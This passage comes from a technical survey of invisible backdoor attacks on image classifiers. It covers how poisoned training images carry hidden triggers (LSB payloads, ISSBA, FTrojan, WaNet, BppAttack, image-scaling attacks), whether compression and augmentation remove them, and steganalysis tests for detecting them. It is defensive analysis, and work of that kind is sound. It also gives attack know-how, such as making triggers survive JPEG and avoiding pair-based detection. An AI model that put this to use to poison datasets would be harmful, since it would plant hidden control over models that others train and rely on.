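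Someone who only contributes data can round, dither and relabel images but can't control how the network is trained. According to Wang, Zhai and Ma, a network trained with the ordinary loss has trouble learning such small changes. Their success rates therefore show what a dishonest training service could do and are a poor guide to what a malicious contributor could achieve. A contributor could strengthen the signal by keeping fewer bits, but at three bits the levels are 36 steps apart, and the dithering would probably show up as grain.

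### Noise written by a neural network

ISSBA varies the trigger between images even more, and it doesn't require control of the training. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) used a pair of networks from neural steganography. An *encoder* takes an image and a short string, such as the name of the target class, and produces a slightly altered image. A *decoder* attempts to recover the string from the altered image.

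The attacker trains the encoder and decoder together on clean images. The loss grows when the decoder misreads the string and when the altered image differs from the original, as measured by pixel values, the LPIPS similarity score and a third network that acts as a critic. The attacker then uses the encoder to write the same string into each image chosen for poisoning, changes the image's label to the target class, and gives the victim the data. The victim trains a classifier on it in the normal way.

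The encoder computes the noise from both the image and the string, so the noise differs between images. The encoder is trained to make changes that are hard to see, and a change hidden by the foliage in one photograph would be obvious in the sky of another. The decoder is trained to recover the string from all of these images, so the two networks learn a code in which many different noise patterns stand for the same string.

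LSB replacement also changes different pixels in different images, but the same string is always in the same place in the lowest bit plane. With ISSBA, no fixed set of pixels contains the string, and averaging the noise over many images wouldn't reveal it.

A classifier can still learn the trigger because the encoder and the string never change. An ISSBA attacker in effect reuses the key, and key reuse made hidden data easy to detect in the experiments by Pibre and colleagues. The decoder also shows that a network can read the string, and the classifier's task is easier because it only has to detect that the string is present. As with the "Apple" payload, though, the classifier may have learned some general trace of the alteration instead of this particular string.

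Zhong and colleagues tested ISSBA as a comparison for their own attack. At a poisoning rate of 10%, ISSBA had a success rate of 99.98% on traffic signs and 99.88% on celebrity faces. It changed each pixel value by about five steps on average for the signs and nearly six for the faces. Filling the lowest bit plane changes a value by half a step on average, so ISSBA's noise is roughly ten times as strong.

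The poisoning rate is a bigger weakness. Li, Li and colleagues also poisoned 10% of the whole training set, and their ImageNet subset had 100,000 images, with 500 in each of 200 classes. Relabelling 10,000 images as one class makes that class about twenty times as large as any other, and about 95% of its images are poisoned. A defender could spot this by counting labels. To avoid that, an attacker would have to poison far fewer images, and the near-perfect success rates don't show that the attack would still work at that lower rate.

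### Changing frequencies

Every image is a sum of waves, with low frequencies describing broad areas and high frequencies describing fine detail. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) computes how much of each wave the image contains, and these amounts are called *coefficients*. Changing one coefficient adds a faint wave across the whole image.

Wang, Yao and colleagues used this to build FTrojan in *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (2021). They separate the image's brightness from its colour, because people are less sensitive to small changes in colour. They apply the DCT to the two colour channels in blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, add a fixed amount to one middle-frequency and one high-frequency coefficient, and convert the result back to an ordinary image. This adds the same pixel pattern to every poisoned image, apart from rounding and clipping.

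The high-frequency wave is the finest the block can hold. It changes sign from each pixel to the next and fades towards the block's edges, so FTrojan was already adding a pattern very close to a checkerboard in 2021, but in colour rather than brightness.

With 5% of the whole training set poisoned and relabelled, the attack succeeded 99.97% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 99.25% on traffic signs. On CIFAR-10, three low-frequency trigger positions gave success rates between 13.72% and 84.16%, while six higher-frequency ones all gave more than 90%. This fits the idea that a trigger works best where natural images vary least. A clean-label version reached 97.69%, but it used a stronger signal and first altered the images to make them harder to recognise. To poison 5% of the whole training set, it would also have to poison half of the target class.

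Wang, Yao and colleagues also report that adding the waves directly to the red, green and blue values works less well, at 95.99% on CIFAR-10. They suggest this is because the frequencies are "more messy" in those channels. A simpler explanation is that this version has a weaker signal. Their image-quality scores imply that it typically changes each value by about 1.3 steps, compared with 2.3 for the version that uses the colour channels.

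*Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* (Yue, Liang and colleagues, 2022) sets the chosen frequency coefficients to fixed values instead of adding a fixed amount to them. If the fixed value is 40, a coefficient that starts at 10 in one image rises by 30, and one that starts at 35 in another rises by 5. The pixel pattern therefore differs between images, even though the final coefficients are the same. The paper's clean-label attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, but it changed the pixels much more than FTrojan did, typically by 16 steps on CIFAR-10.

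A trigger that is faint in an image can stand out in the image's frequency coefficients, as *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (2023) points out about FTrojan. Some attackers therefore use smoother, low-frequency triggers, such as those in *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024).

### Warping the picture

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) moves the picture's content instead of adding anything to it. The method lays a four-by-four grid of control points over the image, chooses a small random displacement for each, and interpolates between them to get a smooth *warping field*. This field shifts every part of the image, by a fraction of a pixel at the default strength. Every poisoned image gets the same field, but the resulting changes in pixel values depend on the image's content, since shifting an edge alters many values and shifting a clear sky alters almost none.

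The attacker again controls the training. Nguyen and Tran warp and relabel 10% of the images. They warp another 20% with randomly disturbed versions of the warping field but leave those labels correct, which forces the network to respond only to the chosen warp. The attack's success rate was 99.55% on CIFAR-10 and 98.78% on traffic signs.

Without the additional images, the attack succeeded about as often, but the network learned something other than the warp. Trigger reconstruction produced a few scattered points, which suggests that the network was responding to small pixel errors left by the warping. A contributor who submits warped images might therefore plant a working backdoor whose real trigger is not the warp. A network learns whatever distinguishes the poisoned images most easily, which may not be what the attacker intended.

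### Can people see these triggers?

Nguyen and Tran explained each attack to 40 people, then asked them to sort 50 traffic-sign images, half of them poisoned, into genuine and altered. Wang, Zhai and Ma repeated the test and included their own attack. The table shows the share of poisoned images that participants took for genuine. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Trigger | Nguyen and Tran | Wang, Zhai and Ma |
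|---|---|---|
| Visible patch | 8.7% | 4.2% |
| Blending | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| SIG | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| WaNet | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| BppAttack | – | 50.7% |

Blending and SIG were even easier to spot than a patch, presumably because they disturb the whole image. Participants in these tests knew what to look for and saw one poisoned image for every clean one, unlike people checking a real dataset. This may explain why they did better than professional annotators, who missed over 86% of clean-label poisoned images. The results also depend on each trigger's strength, and a weaker SIG wave would be harder to see.

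The table below compares the attacks at the settings described above. Changes are in steps out of 255.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | By how much | Same pixel pattern in every image? | Labels changed? | Controls training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blending | Mixes in a fixed picture | Depends on mixing weight, e.g. 20% | Same overlay, but the change varies | Yes | No |
| SIG | Adds a ramp or wave of brightness | Up to 30 (digits) or 20 (signs) | Yes | No | No |
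| Dispersed pattern | Adds random light and dark blocks | 1 to 6 on CIFAR-10 | Yes | Yes | Assumed, but may not be needed |
| Checkerboard | Makes alternate pixels lighter and darker | 10, or 16 on larger images | Yes | No | No |
| BppAttack | Rounds values to 32 levels and dithers | About 4 from rounding, more with dithering | No | Yes | Yes |
| ISSBA | Adds noise that encodes a string | 5 to 6 on average | No | Yes | No |
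| FTrojan | Adds two fine waves of colour | Typically 2.3 on CIFAR-10 | Yes | Yes, except in one variant | No |
| Fixed coefficients (Yue and colleagues) | Sets chosen frequencies to fixed values | Typically 16 on CIFAR-10 | No | No | No |
| WaNet | Shifts the picture's content | A fraction of a pixel | No, but the warping field is the same | Yes | Yes |

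## Do compression, resizing and augmentation destroy a hidden trigger?

Ordinary image processing destroys some hidden triggers and barely affects others. Whether a trigger survives depends mainly on how coarse its pattern is and how strongly it changes the pixel values.

### Overwriting the low bits

A defender can fill an image's least significant bits (LSBs) with random values before training. Wang, Zhao and colleagues point out that this disables a trigger hidden in those bits. It also barely changes the picture.

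The defender has to overwrite enough bit planes, though. The "Apple" payload fills the lowest plane of a CIFAR-10 image and puts another 928 bits in the second. In the earlier toy calculation, those 928 bits alone would add about 928 to a score that varies by about 305 from picture to picture. That signal is as clear as the one from the whole lowest plane, so overwriting only the lowest plane might leave a working trigger. Some attacks use four planes, and randomising that many would add visible grain to a clear sky.

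Overwriting also does not remove stronger triggers. Randomising two bits adds noise of about 1.6 steps, while the checkerboard trigger changes every pixel by 10. *I2I Backdoor* (2024) tested a related defence, reducing the bit depth of the inputs, on models that turn one image into another, and reports that the attack stayed highly effective.

Adding random noise to the whole picture is less reliable than overwriting. In *SUDS*, Robinette, Wang and colleagues (2023) hid small pictures in the low bits of other images and then added noise of about five steps, but the hidden pictures were still clearly recognisable.

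### What JPEG does to a payload

JPEG compression scrambles the low bits of pixel values as a side effect. The encoder splits the image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks, applies the discrete cosine transform to each block and rounds each coefficient to a multiple of a set step size. The steps are larger for higher frequencies, which people see less well, and at lower quality settings.

The table uses a greyscale block whose rows all repeat the row that carried the letter A in the LSB example. Because the rows are identical, only eight of the 64 coefficients are nonzero. The table shows those eight at quality 75 with the standard JPEG steps, after the usual subtraction of 128 from every pixel.

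| Half-waves across the block | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 114 | −8.1 | 9.2 | 5.2 | −8.0 | 2.3 | −3.8 | −2.6 |
| Rounding step | 8 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 26 | 31 |
| After rounding | 112 | −6 | 10 | 8 | −12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Converting the rounded coefficients back into pixels gives this row:

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
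| Value before JPEG | 142 | 143 | 140 | 140 | 140 | 144 | 146 | 143 |
| Value after JPEG | 142 | 143 | 141 | 138 | 140 | 145 | 145 | 142 |
| Payload bit before | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lowest bit after | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

After compression, no pixel value has changed by more than two levels, but half of the payload bits are wrong, which is no better than guessing. Flipping the lowest bit of one pixel changes each coefficient by at most 0.25, and the smallest rounding step at this quality is 5, so a single flipped bit usually disappears.

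The same arithmetic explains why low-frequency patterns survive. At a strength of 20 on a 32-pixel image, the SIG wave's largest coefficients are about 74, 63 and 48. The rounding steps for those coefficients are only 5, 8 and 12, so rounding hardly changes the wave.

A checkerboard puts most of its energy into the finest wave, where the rounding step is 50. At a strength of 10, its main coefficient is about 66, which rounds to 50, so the pattern should survive in a weaker form. At a strength of 3, the coefficient is about 20 and rounds to zero. FTrojan's fine waves are even fainter, and they are in the colour channels, which JPEG encoders usually store at half the width and height. Shrinking them this way averages neighbouring pixels, which removes most of an alternating pattern.

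### Attack success after compression

*Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* tested the effect of applying JPEG compression to both clean and poisoned images before training. The three attacks below each succeeded more than 99% of the time on CIFAR-10 in their original tests, which used uncompressed images.

| Trigger, ResNet-18 network | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|---|
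| FTrojan | 10.8% | 30.0% | 30.2% |
| BppAttack | 43.9% | 43.2% | 30.9% |
| WaNet | 73.3% | 72.0% | 77.3% |

FTrojan's 10.8% is about what a clean model would score on ten classes if the count includes images that already belong to the target class. WaNet does best, presumably because it shifts the picture's content smoothly. But its success rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 17.4% with a different network, MobileNetV2, so a trigger's survival in one test doesn't reliably predict its survival in another.

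An attacker who controls the encoder can prevent much of this damage. Some encoders can use more data for chosen parts of an image. With a neural-network codec, keeping more detail in the parts that mattered to the trigger raised FTrojan's success on CIFAR-10 from 12.5% to 94.9%. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* presents this mainly as a way to preserve the original trigger. However, when the experimenters removed the trigger and kept only the uneven compression, the attacks still succeeded 41% to 48% of the time, so the networks had evidently learned the compression pattern as well.

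In the same work, uneven compression alone, without the original trigger, succeeded 97.2% of the time on CIFAR-10 with JPEG. Recompressing the images is only a partial defence. On traffic signs, this attack still succeeded 88.9% of the time after recompression at quality 75, and 73.3% at quality 50.

Compressing images with a codec the attacker didn't expect may work better. Tuning a clean-label trigger called Narcissus to one neural codec raised its success rate from 23.5% to 67.5%, but with another codec the same trigger's success rate was only 11.1%. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it covers only one pair of codecs.

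Attackers can also compensate by poisoning more images. *Check Your Other Door!* (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a frequency-based trigger and included JPEG compression in the training. With 0.1% of the training set poisoned, the attack succeeded 69.0% of the time. That fell to 2.0% when training also passed images through an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds them. With 1% poisoned, the attack succeeded 97.4% of the time without the autoencoder and 95.8% with it. *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) adds compressed copies of the poisoned images to the training set, and its success rate on compressed test images approaches 100% as the number of copies grows.

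Li, Li and colleagues explain that ISSBA takes its encoder settings from StegaStamp, a system for hiding web links in printed photographs. During training, StegaStamp blurs, recompresses and warps each image before the decoder reads it. The encoder can therefore keep its loss low only by writing the string in patterns that survive this damage, which rules out most of the fine detail that JPEG discards. These patterns need a stronger signal. On ImageNet photographs, ISSBA's image-quality score implies a typical change of about 11 steps, and the largest changes reach about 83.

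### Resizing, cropping and flipping

Training programs also change the geometry of images, partly to fit the network's input size and partly to add *augmentation*, random variation that helps a model generalise. Most entries in this table follow from the arithmetic of each step.

| Step | What happens to pixel values | Triggers at risk | Triggers likely to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | The same shift and scaling in every image | None | All |
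| Flipping | Values move to mirrored positions | Patches in one corner | Symmetric patterns |
| Cropping by a few pixels | Values move slightly and some edges disappear | Patches at the edge | Patterns covering the image |
| Rotation or enlargement | Each new value mixes several neighbours | LSB payloads | Smooth waves, blended pictures |
| Shrinking with averaging | Each new value averages a small area | LSB payloads, checkerboards | Smooth waves, blended pictures |

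Halving an image by averaging each square of four pixels removes a one-pixel checkerboard completely, because every square contains two light and two dark pixels. The attacker can avoid this by supplying images at the size the network uses.

Augmentation can help the attacker. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, random flips and two-pixel crops made a trigger in one corner essentially ineffective, but made the same trigger more successful when it was placed in all four corners. *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers* (2022) found that rotations, resized crops and flips damaged fixed triggers, but triggers covering the whole image still worked.

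Stronger augmentation is more effective against patches. CutMix, which replaces part of each training image with part of another, reduced the success rate of a 4 by 4 patch from 100% to 36% in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020). Mixup, which averages whole images, did not defend against the patch. CutMix can cut a patch in two, but a pattern that covers the whole image would still be present in the part that remains.

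### Triggers that appear only after shrinking

Shrinking can also create a trigger. Many scaling programs compute each new pixel from a few of the old ones and ignore the rest. When bilinear scaling reduces an image from 256 to 32 pixels a side, each new pixel replaces 64 old ones but depends on at most four of them. An attacker who changes only those pixels can make the small image show something barely visible in the large one.

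Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, describe this as an optimisation problem. Given a source image S and a target image T, the attacker looks for the smallest change Δ such that

‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε

The left side is the largest difference between a pixel of the shrunken image and the matching pixel of the target. Quiring and Rieck set ε to 1. The attacker has to know the scaling algorithm and the network's input size, both of which an insider could easily find out.

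In one experiment, researchers enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 256 by 256 pixels and hid in them a black square that appeared only when the training program shrank the images again. Hiding the square did not reduce the attack's success, which was almost perfect with 5% of the training data poisoned. The large images still contained some noise where the square would appear, but a person checking them quickly would probably miss it.

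This method can make a dirty-label attack look correctly labelled. *Decamouflage* (2020) gives the example of an attacker who wants to pass as the administrator in a face-recognition system. The stored file shows the administrator's face and has the administrator's label. The shrunken image shows a different person wearing black-framed glasses, so the network learns to connect the glasses with the administrator.

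Quiring and Rieck tested two detectors that shrink an image, enlarge it again and compare the result with the original. Both missed a hidden square trigger because it changed too little of the image. When the attacker blended a faint second picture into the whole image, the better detector caught 94.5% of the altered images at a false positive rate of 1%, but a modified attack greatly reduced its detection rate.

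An auditor therefore has to inspect the images the network will receive as well as the stored files. To produce those images, the auditor has to run the project's own scaling code with the same algorithm and output size, since the hidden picture may not appear if either is different.

### Purifying images with generative models

A more thorough approach is to rebuild each image with a model trained on normal images. SUDS compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs it from them, which leaves little room for hidden data. It needs only clean images for training, so its users don't need to know how the data was hidden.

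Robinette and colleagues tested it on a digit classifier trained on images, 40% of which contained a second, hidden digit. Cleaning the test images reduced attack success from 93.26% to 0.56%, and accuracy on clean digits fell only from 98.03% to 97.18%. The classifier still had its backdoor. The reconstructions were also noticeably worse on colour images.

Zhou, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *DataElixir*, purify the training set itself. They use a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. For each training image, the method works as follows:

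1. Add noise and remove it again, five times over, keeping 50 of the intermediate images.
2. Classify these with a model trained on the suspect data. If the prediction changes from the given label to another, the label probably depended on a trigger.
3. Find the target class, where such changes are unusually common and lead to many different labels.
4. Replace suspect images in that class with purified versions and give them the labels that fit their content.

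With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the results included:

| Attack | Poisoned images found | Attack success afterwards | Clean accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blending | 99.18% | 1.11% | 93.15% |
| ISSBA | 98.62% | 1.31% | 93.23% |
| WaNet | 99.40% | 1.00% | 92.61% |
| Low-frequency trigger | 95.74% | 4.61% | 93.65% |

Average clean accuracy was slightly higher than without the defence. The low-frequency trigger was the hardest to remove, which makes sense because added noise obscures fine detail before it affects broad patterns.

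The method also depends on a trustworthy diffusion model. When Zhou and colleagues used one trained on images containing the BadNets trigger, BadNets still succeeded 99.76% of the time, although the same model removed other triggers. Downloading a ready-made model carries a similar risk, because *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) describes diffusion models that generate normal-looking training images with hidden triggers. Diffusion is also slow, needing hundreds of steps per image, so *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) proposes a faster type of generative model.

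The near-zero attack success rates reported in 2023 apply to the attacks of that time, and purification has been less effective against newer ones. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* reports that purification with DataElixir reduced attack success only from 98.27% to 78.28% on a CIFAR-10 dataset, and from 72.44% to 51.20% on ten ImageNet classes.

Some defences clean inputs only when the model is in use. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes a method that replaces suspicious regions of an input and checks whether the prediction changes. This reduced attack success to as little as 1.16%. The method skips large regions to avoid erasing the main object, so it seems likely to struggle with a faint pattern across the whole picture.

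### What wiping loses

Overwriting or recompressing every image may remove a trigger, but it also destroys the evidence that somebody planted one. The defender doesn't learn which images were poisoned, which class was the target or who supplied the files, and the same contributor can try again with a trigger more likely to survive the processing. In a dirty-label attack, the wrong labels also stay in the dataset.

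Quiring and Rieck note that safer scaling algorithms block their attack without revealing that anyone tampered with the data. SUDS has the same limitation. Robinette and colleagues found that its internal representation could not separate clean images from those with hidden data.

DataElixir compares each image with its cleaned version, which can preserve some of the evidence. On CIFAR-10, it wrongly flagged only 1.27% of clean images on average. *UltraClean* (Zhao and Lao, 2023) measures how much a model's output changes when simple filters smooth an image, then deletes the images with the largest changes. It found 97.78% of poisoned images in dirty-label attacks, but at a setting that deletes 30% of the training set.

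Both comparisons require the original files. A platform that recompresses uploads and discards the originals may disable an LSB trigger without detecting it.

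## Can a single image be tested for a hidden payload?

A defender who tests each file before cleaning it can keep the evidence of an attack. The tests come from steganalysis, the detection of hidden data, and most don't need the unaltered original or a model trained on the suspect dataset.

### Counting pairs of values

LSB replacement leaves a pixel's seven higher bits unchanged, so it can turn a value of 142 into 143, or 143 into 142, but can't turn either into any other value. The 256 possible values therefore form 128 pairs (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on). In a photograph, the two values in a pair usually occur different numbers of times. A random payload that covers the whole image makes each pixel equally likely to end up with either value in its pair, so the two counts become nearly equal.

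Westfeld and Pfitzmann (2000), in *Attacks on Steganographic Systems*, built a chi-square test on this effect. Let aₖ be the number of pixels with the value 2k, and bₖ the number with the value 2k + 1. Under a random payload, the expected count for each value is half their sum. Squaring each count's distance from that expectation, dividing by the expectation and adding everything up gives, in the usual form of the test,

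χ² = Σ (aₖ − bₖ)² / (aₖ + bₖ)

If the image uses K pairs, a random payload produces a χ² of about K. A clean photograph usually produces a much larger value, so a small χ² is suspicious.

The table works this out for 400 pixels that use only four pairs. The counts are invented.

| Values | Clean image | Random payload | "Apple" payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 and 141 | 60 and 40 | 53 and 47 | 58 and 42 |
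| 142 and 143 | 80 and 50 | 62 and 68 | 80 and 50 |
| 144 and 145 | 45 and 75 | 58 and 62 | 70 and 50 |
| 146 and 147 | 30 and 20 | 27 and 23 | 31 and 19 |
| χ² | 20.4 | 1.1 | 15.7 |
| Chance that a random payload gives a χ² this large | 0.04% | 90% | 0.3% |

In the clean image, the first pair adds 20²/100, or 4, to the total. A random payload would almost never leave the pairs as uneven as they are in the clean image's column, but it would produce pairs like those in the second column.

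*Reliable Detection of LSB Steganography in Color and Grayscale Images* (Fridrich, Goljan and Du, 2001) reports that the test is very reliable when the defender knows where the payload is, for example when it fills the image in order from the first pixel. If the payload is scattered at random, the test works only when there are almost as many payload bits as pixels. In *Detecting Low Embedding Rates*, Westfeld lowered that limit to about 0.2 bits per pixel in colour images by grouping values into broader categories before counting them.

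### Why the word "Apple" passes the test

The "Apple" trigger is hard for the test to detect, even though it fills the whole lowest plane in order, which should make detection easy. The test assumes that the payload has as many ones as zeros, but the five letters of "Apple" contain only 16 ones in 40 bits. About 60% of the values in each pair become even and 40% odd. This gives the χ² of 15.7 in the table, which is much closer to the clean image's value than to the random payload's.

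The mismatch grows with the size of the image. A 60:40 split adds (0.6 − 0.4)², or 0.04, to χ² for each value, or about 123 over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. If the image uses all 128 pairs, a random payload would score about 128, give or take 16, while "Apple" would score about 246, so the test would not flag it.

The repair is to stop assuming an even split and to check only whether all the pairs have the *same* split. Let q be the share of odd values in the whole image and nₖ the number of pixels in pair k. The adapted statistic is

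χ² = Σ (bₖ − q nₖ)² / (nₖ q(1 − q))

For the "Apple" column, q is 161/400 and χ² drops to 0.5. The statistic is 1.1 for the random payload and 18.3 for the clean image, so the adapted test separates both payloads from the clean image.

An even simpler check, counting the odd values, would probably catch this trigger. In most photographs, about half of all values are odd, and with 3,072 values chance moves that share by only about 0.9 percentage points. The trigger's share of 40% is 11 times that far from half. Large areas of pure black would make this check unreliable, since 0 is even. In plain English text, the first bit of every character is also 0, so every eighth value would be even in the order the bits were written. A defender who guessed that order could read the lowest bits as text and find "AppleAppleApple".

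An attacker can prevent this by encrypting the text or using a random string, but that restores the even split, so the original chi-square test applies.

*An Easy yet Effective Method for Detecting Spatial Domain LSB Steganography* (2014) describes a related trace in JPEG copies of greyscale photographs. When text messages had replaced one to three of the lowest bit planes in the originals, the histograms of the copies showed alternating peaks and valleys. The bits of plain text are unevenly distributed, which may have contributed to this pattern, so the result is weak evidence about random payloads.

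### Estimating the size of the payload

Pair counts ignore where the pixels are. Fridrich and colleagues used the fact that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, in a method called RS analysis:

1. Divide the image into small groups of neighbouring pixels. Measure the roughness of each group by adding up the differences between neighbours.
2. Swap some of the values in each group with their partners (142 with 143, 144 with 145). Count how many groups become rougher and how many become smoother.
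3. Start again from the original image, but shift the pairs by one (141 with 142, 143 with 144).

Either kind of swap adds a little noise to a clean photograph, so more groups become rougher than smoother, by about the same margin for both swaps. A random payload removes the margin for the ordinary swap, because that swap then only replaces one random bit with another. The payload makes the margin for the shifted swap larger than in a clean image, because the shifted swap moves 142 down to 141 and 143 up to 144, so two neighbours that differed by one step now differ by three.

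To turn this into an estimate, let d₀ be the share of groups that become rougher minus the share that become smoother under the ordinary swap, and e₀ the same difference under the shifted swap. Flip the lowest bit of every pixel and measure both again to get d₁ and e₁. Then solve

2(d₁ + d₀)x² + (e₀ − e₁ − d₁ − 3d₀)x + d₀ − e₀ = 0

and take the solution closer to zero. The share of pixels that carry payload bits is p = x / (x − ½). In a clean image, d₀ and e₀ are about equal, so x and p are close to zero.

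Fridrich and colleagues tested this on a colour photograph of 1,024 by 744 pixels with payloads that used 5% of the available bits and flipped roughly 2.45% of them. Estimates of the flipped share ranged from 2.41% to 2.85% across three steganography programs and three colour channels. The estimates were less accurate for a smaller scanned photograph, ranging from 10.3% to 13.8% when 10% of the bits were flipped and reaching about 2.5% when the scan had no payload. Fridrich and colleagues estimated that payloads below 0.005 bits per pixel would escape detection in high-quality images.

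*Detection of LSB Steganography via Sample Pair Analysis* (Dumitrescu, Wu and Wang, 2003) introduces *sample-pairs analysis*, which reaches almost the same result with simpler counts. Replacing least significant bits can turn two neighbouring 142s into 142 and 143, but never into 142 and 141. It therefore makes one kind of difference between neighbouring pixels more common than another, although the two are equally common in clean photographs.

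Out of N pairs of neighbours, let X be the number in which the second value is even and larger than the first, or odd and smaller. Let Y be the number in which it is even and smaller, or odd and larger. Let C be the number in which both values belong to the same closed pair, such as 142 and 143. In a clean image, X and Y are about equal. The payload's share of the pixels, p, is the smaller solution of

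(C/2)p² + (2X − N)p + Y − X = 0

Suppose a clean image has 10,000 pairs of neighbouring pixels, with X and Y both at 4,000 and C at 3,000. Writing random bits into half the pixels changes X to about 3,750 and Y to about 4,625, and leaves C unchanged. The equation becomes 1,500p² − 2,500p + 875 = 0, and its smaller solution is 0.5, which matches the fraction of pixels overwritten.

Dumitrescu and colleagues tried the method on 29 photographs. They treated an image as suspicious if the estimate was above 1.8% of the pixels.

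| Share of pixels carrying payload | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Flagged 13.79% of clean images |
| 3% | Missed 11.03% |
| 5% to 20% | Missed none |

RS analysis did almost as well on the same images. Flagging 13.79% of clean images would mean almost 7,000 false alarms in CIFAR-10, but a defender looking for backdoors can use a higher threshold, because a payload that fills the lowest bit plane should give an estimate near 100%.

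### What small images and JPEG storage do to these tests

Most of this evidence comes from photographs far larger than the images in backdoor experiments. Fridrich and colleagues ran RS analysis on 331 clean images of 250 by 350 pixels, and the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.5% of the pixels. They note that estimates vary more for smaller images because these contain fewer groups of pixels. One colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image has only 256 groups of four pixels, compared with almost 22,000 in those photographs. If the standard deviation grows with the square root of the ratio between these counts, it would be about 4.6% for the CIFAR-10 channel.

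That would still be accurate enough to detect a payload that fills a bit plane, which flips about 50% of the bits, but it is probably optimistic. Shrinking a photograph brings distant details next to each other, so neighbouring pixels differ more, which makes RS analysis less accurate. A payload in one 16 by 16 block, like the one in *LBP-LSB Co-Optimisation for Dynamic Unseen Backdoor Attacks*, would leave only 64 groups per colour channel to measure, and the defender would have to search for the block.

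Small image size weakens the chi-square test more. If the two counts in each pair of a clean photograph differ by 5% of their sum, each value adds 0.0025 to χ². On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, this adds up to about 376, well above the chance variation of about 16. On a CIFAR-10 image, it adds up to less than 8, so the clean image looks as if it had a random payload, and the test would flag many clean images.

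If the dataset stores its images as JPEG files, compression has already scrambled any payload in the low bits, leaving nothing to find. But a payload can be detected if the attacker wrote it into a photograph that was once a JPEG and saved the result losslessly. JPEG compression restricts the coefficients of each block of pixels to certain values. Flipping a few bits changes the coefficients by much less than the gaps between those values, which leaves a block that no JPEG file could have produced. Fridrich and colleagues therefore call former JPEGs "a very poor choice" of carrier. Resizing the photograph before writing the payload would erase this evidence, and training images are often resized.

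### Steganalysers that learn from examples

All of these tests rely on values staying within closed pairs, which an attacker can easily prevent. Whenever a value's last bit is wrong, the attacker adds or subtracts one at random instead of overwriting the bit, so a 142 whose last bit must be 1 becomes either 141 or 143. The payload is the same, but values can now leave their pairs. ISSBA's noise and the SIG wave can also move values out of their pairs.

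More general steganalysers learn the difference between carrier images and altered copies. A *rich model* predicts each pixel from its neighbours and keeps only the prediction errors, which removes most of the picture. It then counts how often each combination of errors occurs in neighbouring pixels and passes thousands of these counts to a classifier. Neural steganalysers also learn what to measure. *Defining Cost Function of Steganography with Large Language Models* (2025) describes one of them, SRNet, as a widely adopted baseline that learns its own filters, whereas earlier networks used fixed, handcrafted ones.

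*StegGNN* (2026) found that SRNet could detect data hidden by one method with more than 95% accuracy after retraining on at least 100 pairs of carrier and altered images. Someone who intercepts a secret message rarely has such pairs, but a defender can easily make them for LSB replacement by writing random payloads into trusted images. For ISSBA, the defender would have to train an encoder and hope that it leaves traces similar to those of the attacker's encoder.

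Detection depends heavily on the payload's size and placement. At 0.4 bits per pixel, the networks of Pibre and colleagues did well only when all the images shared a key. A backdoor payload that fills the lowest plane uses a full bit per value and puts the same string in the same place every time, so it should be even easier to detect.

If 1% of the training set were poisoned, most of the images flagged by a test with 95% accuracy would be clean. The test is still useful for choosing which images to inspect more closely, and comparing the flagged images may reveal a shared payload.

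Nobody appears to have published a test of chi-square, RS, sample-pairs or SRNet detection on a poisoned training set. The case for using them against LSB triggers is inferred from results on ordinary photographs with ordinary hidden messages. That inference is reasonable, and the attackers seem to agree. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2019), another paper on the attack that used the "Apple" payload, says that LSB replacement leaves traces that software can detect. It gives this as a reason to expect a network to learn the trigger.

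### Gaps left by reduced colour depth

Wang, Zhai and Ma's BppAttack needs a different test because it rounds every value to one of 32 levels. Dithering changes which level a pixel gets but adds no new levels. Each colour channel can therefore contain only the values 0, 8, 16, 25, 33 and so on up to 255, and a histogram of a poisoned image would show spikes at those values with gaps between them.

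The first test to try is counting the distinct values in one color channel. A channel of a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so a photograph whose values spread evenly over a range of 150 steps would use nearly all 150 of them, while a BppAttack image can use at most 32. The count alone would also flag some dark or foggy pictures that use only a narrow range of values. Checking the spacing should remove most of these false alarms, because the values in those pictures are next to each other, while BppAttack's are about eight steps apart.

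Ordinary editing also leaves some pixel values unused. Stretching the range 0–200 to 0–255 spreads 201 values over 256, so 55 are unused. An image with 224 unused values is easy to tell apart from one stretched this way. It would be harder to distinguish from pictures converted from older graphics formats with five bits per colour, because they can have the same 32 values.

This check works only on losslessly stored images at their original size, because JPEG compression, resizing or slight blurring fills in the gaps. It also fails when a dishonest training service adds the trigger during training and never shows anyone the altered images. Wang, Zhai and Ma designed the attack for this situation.

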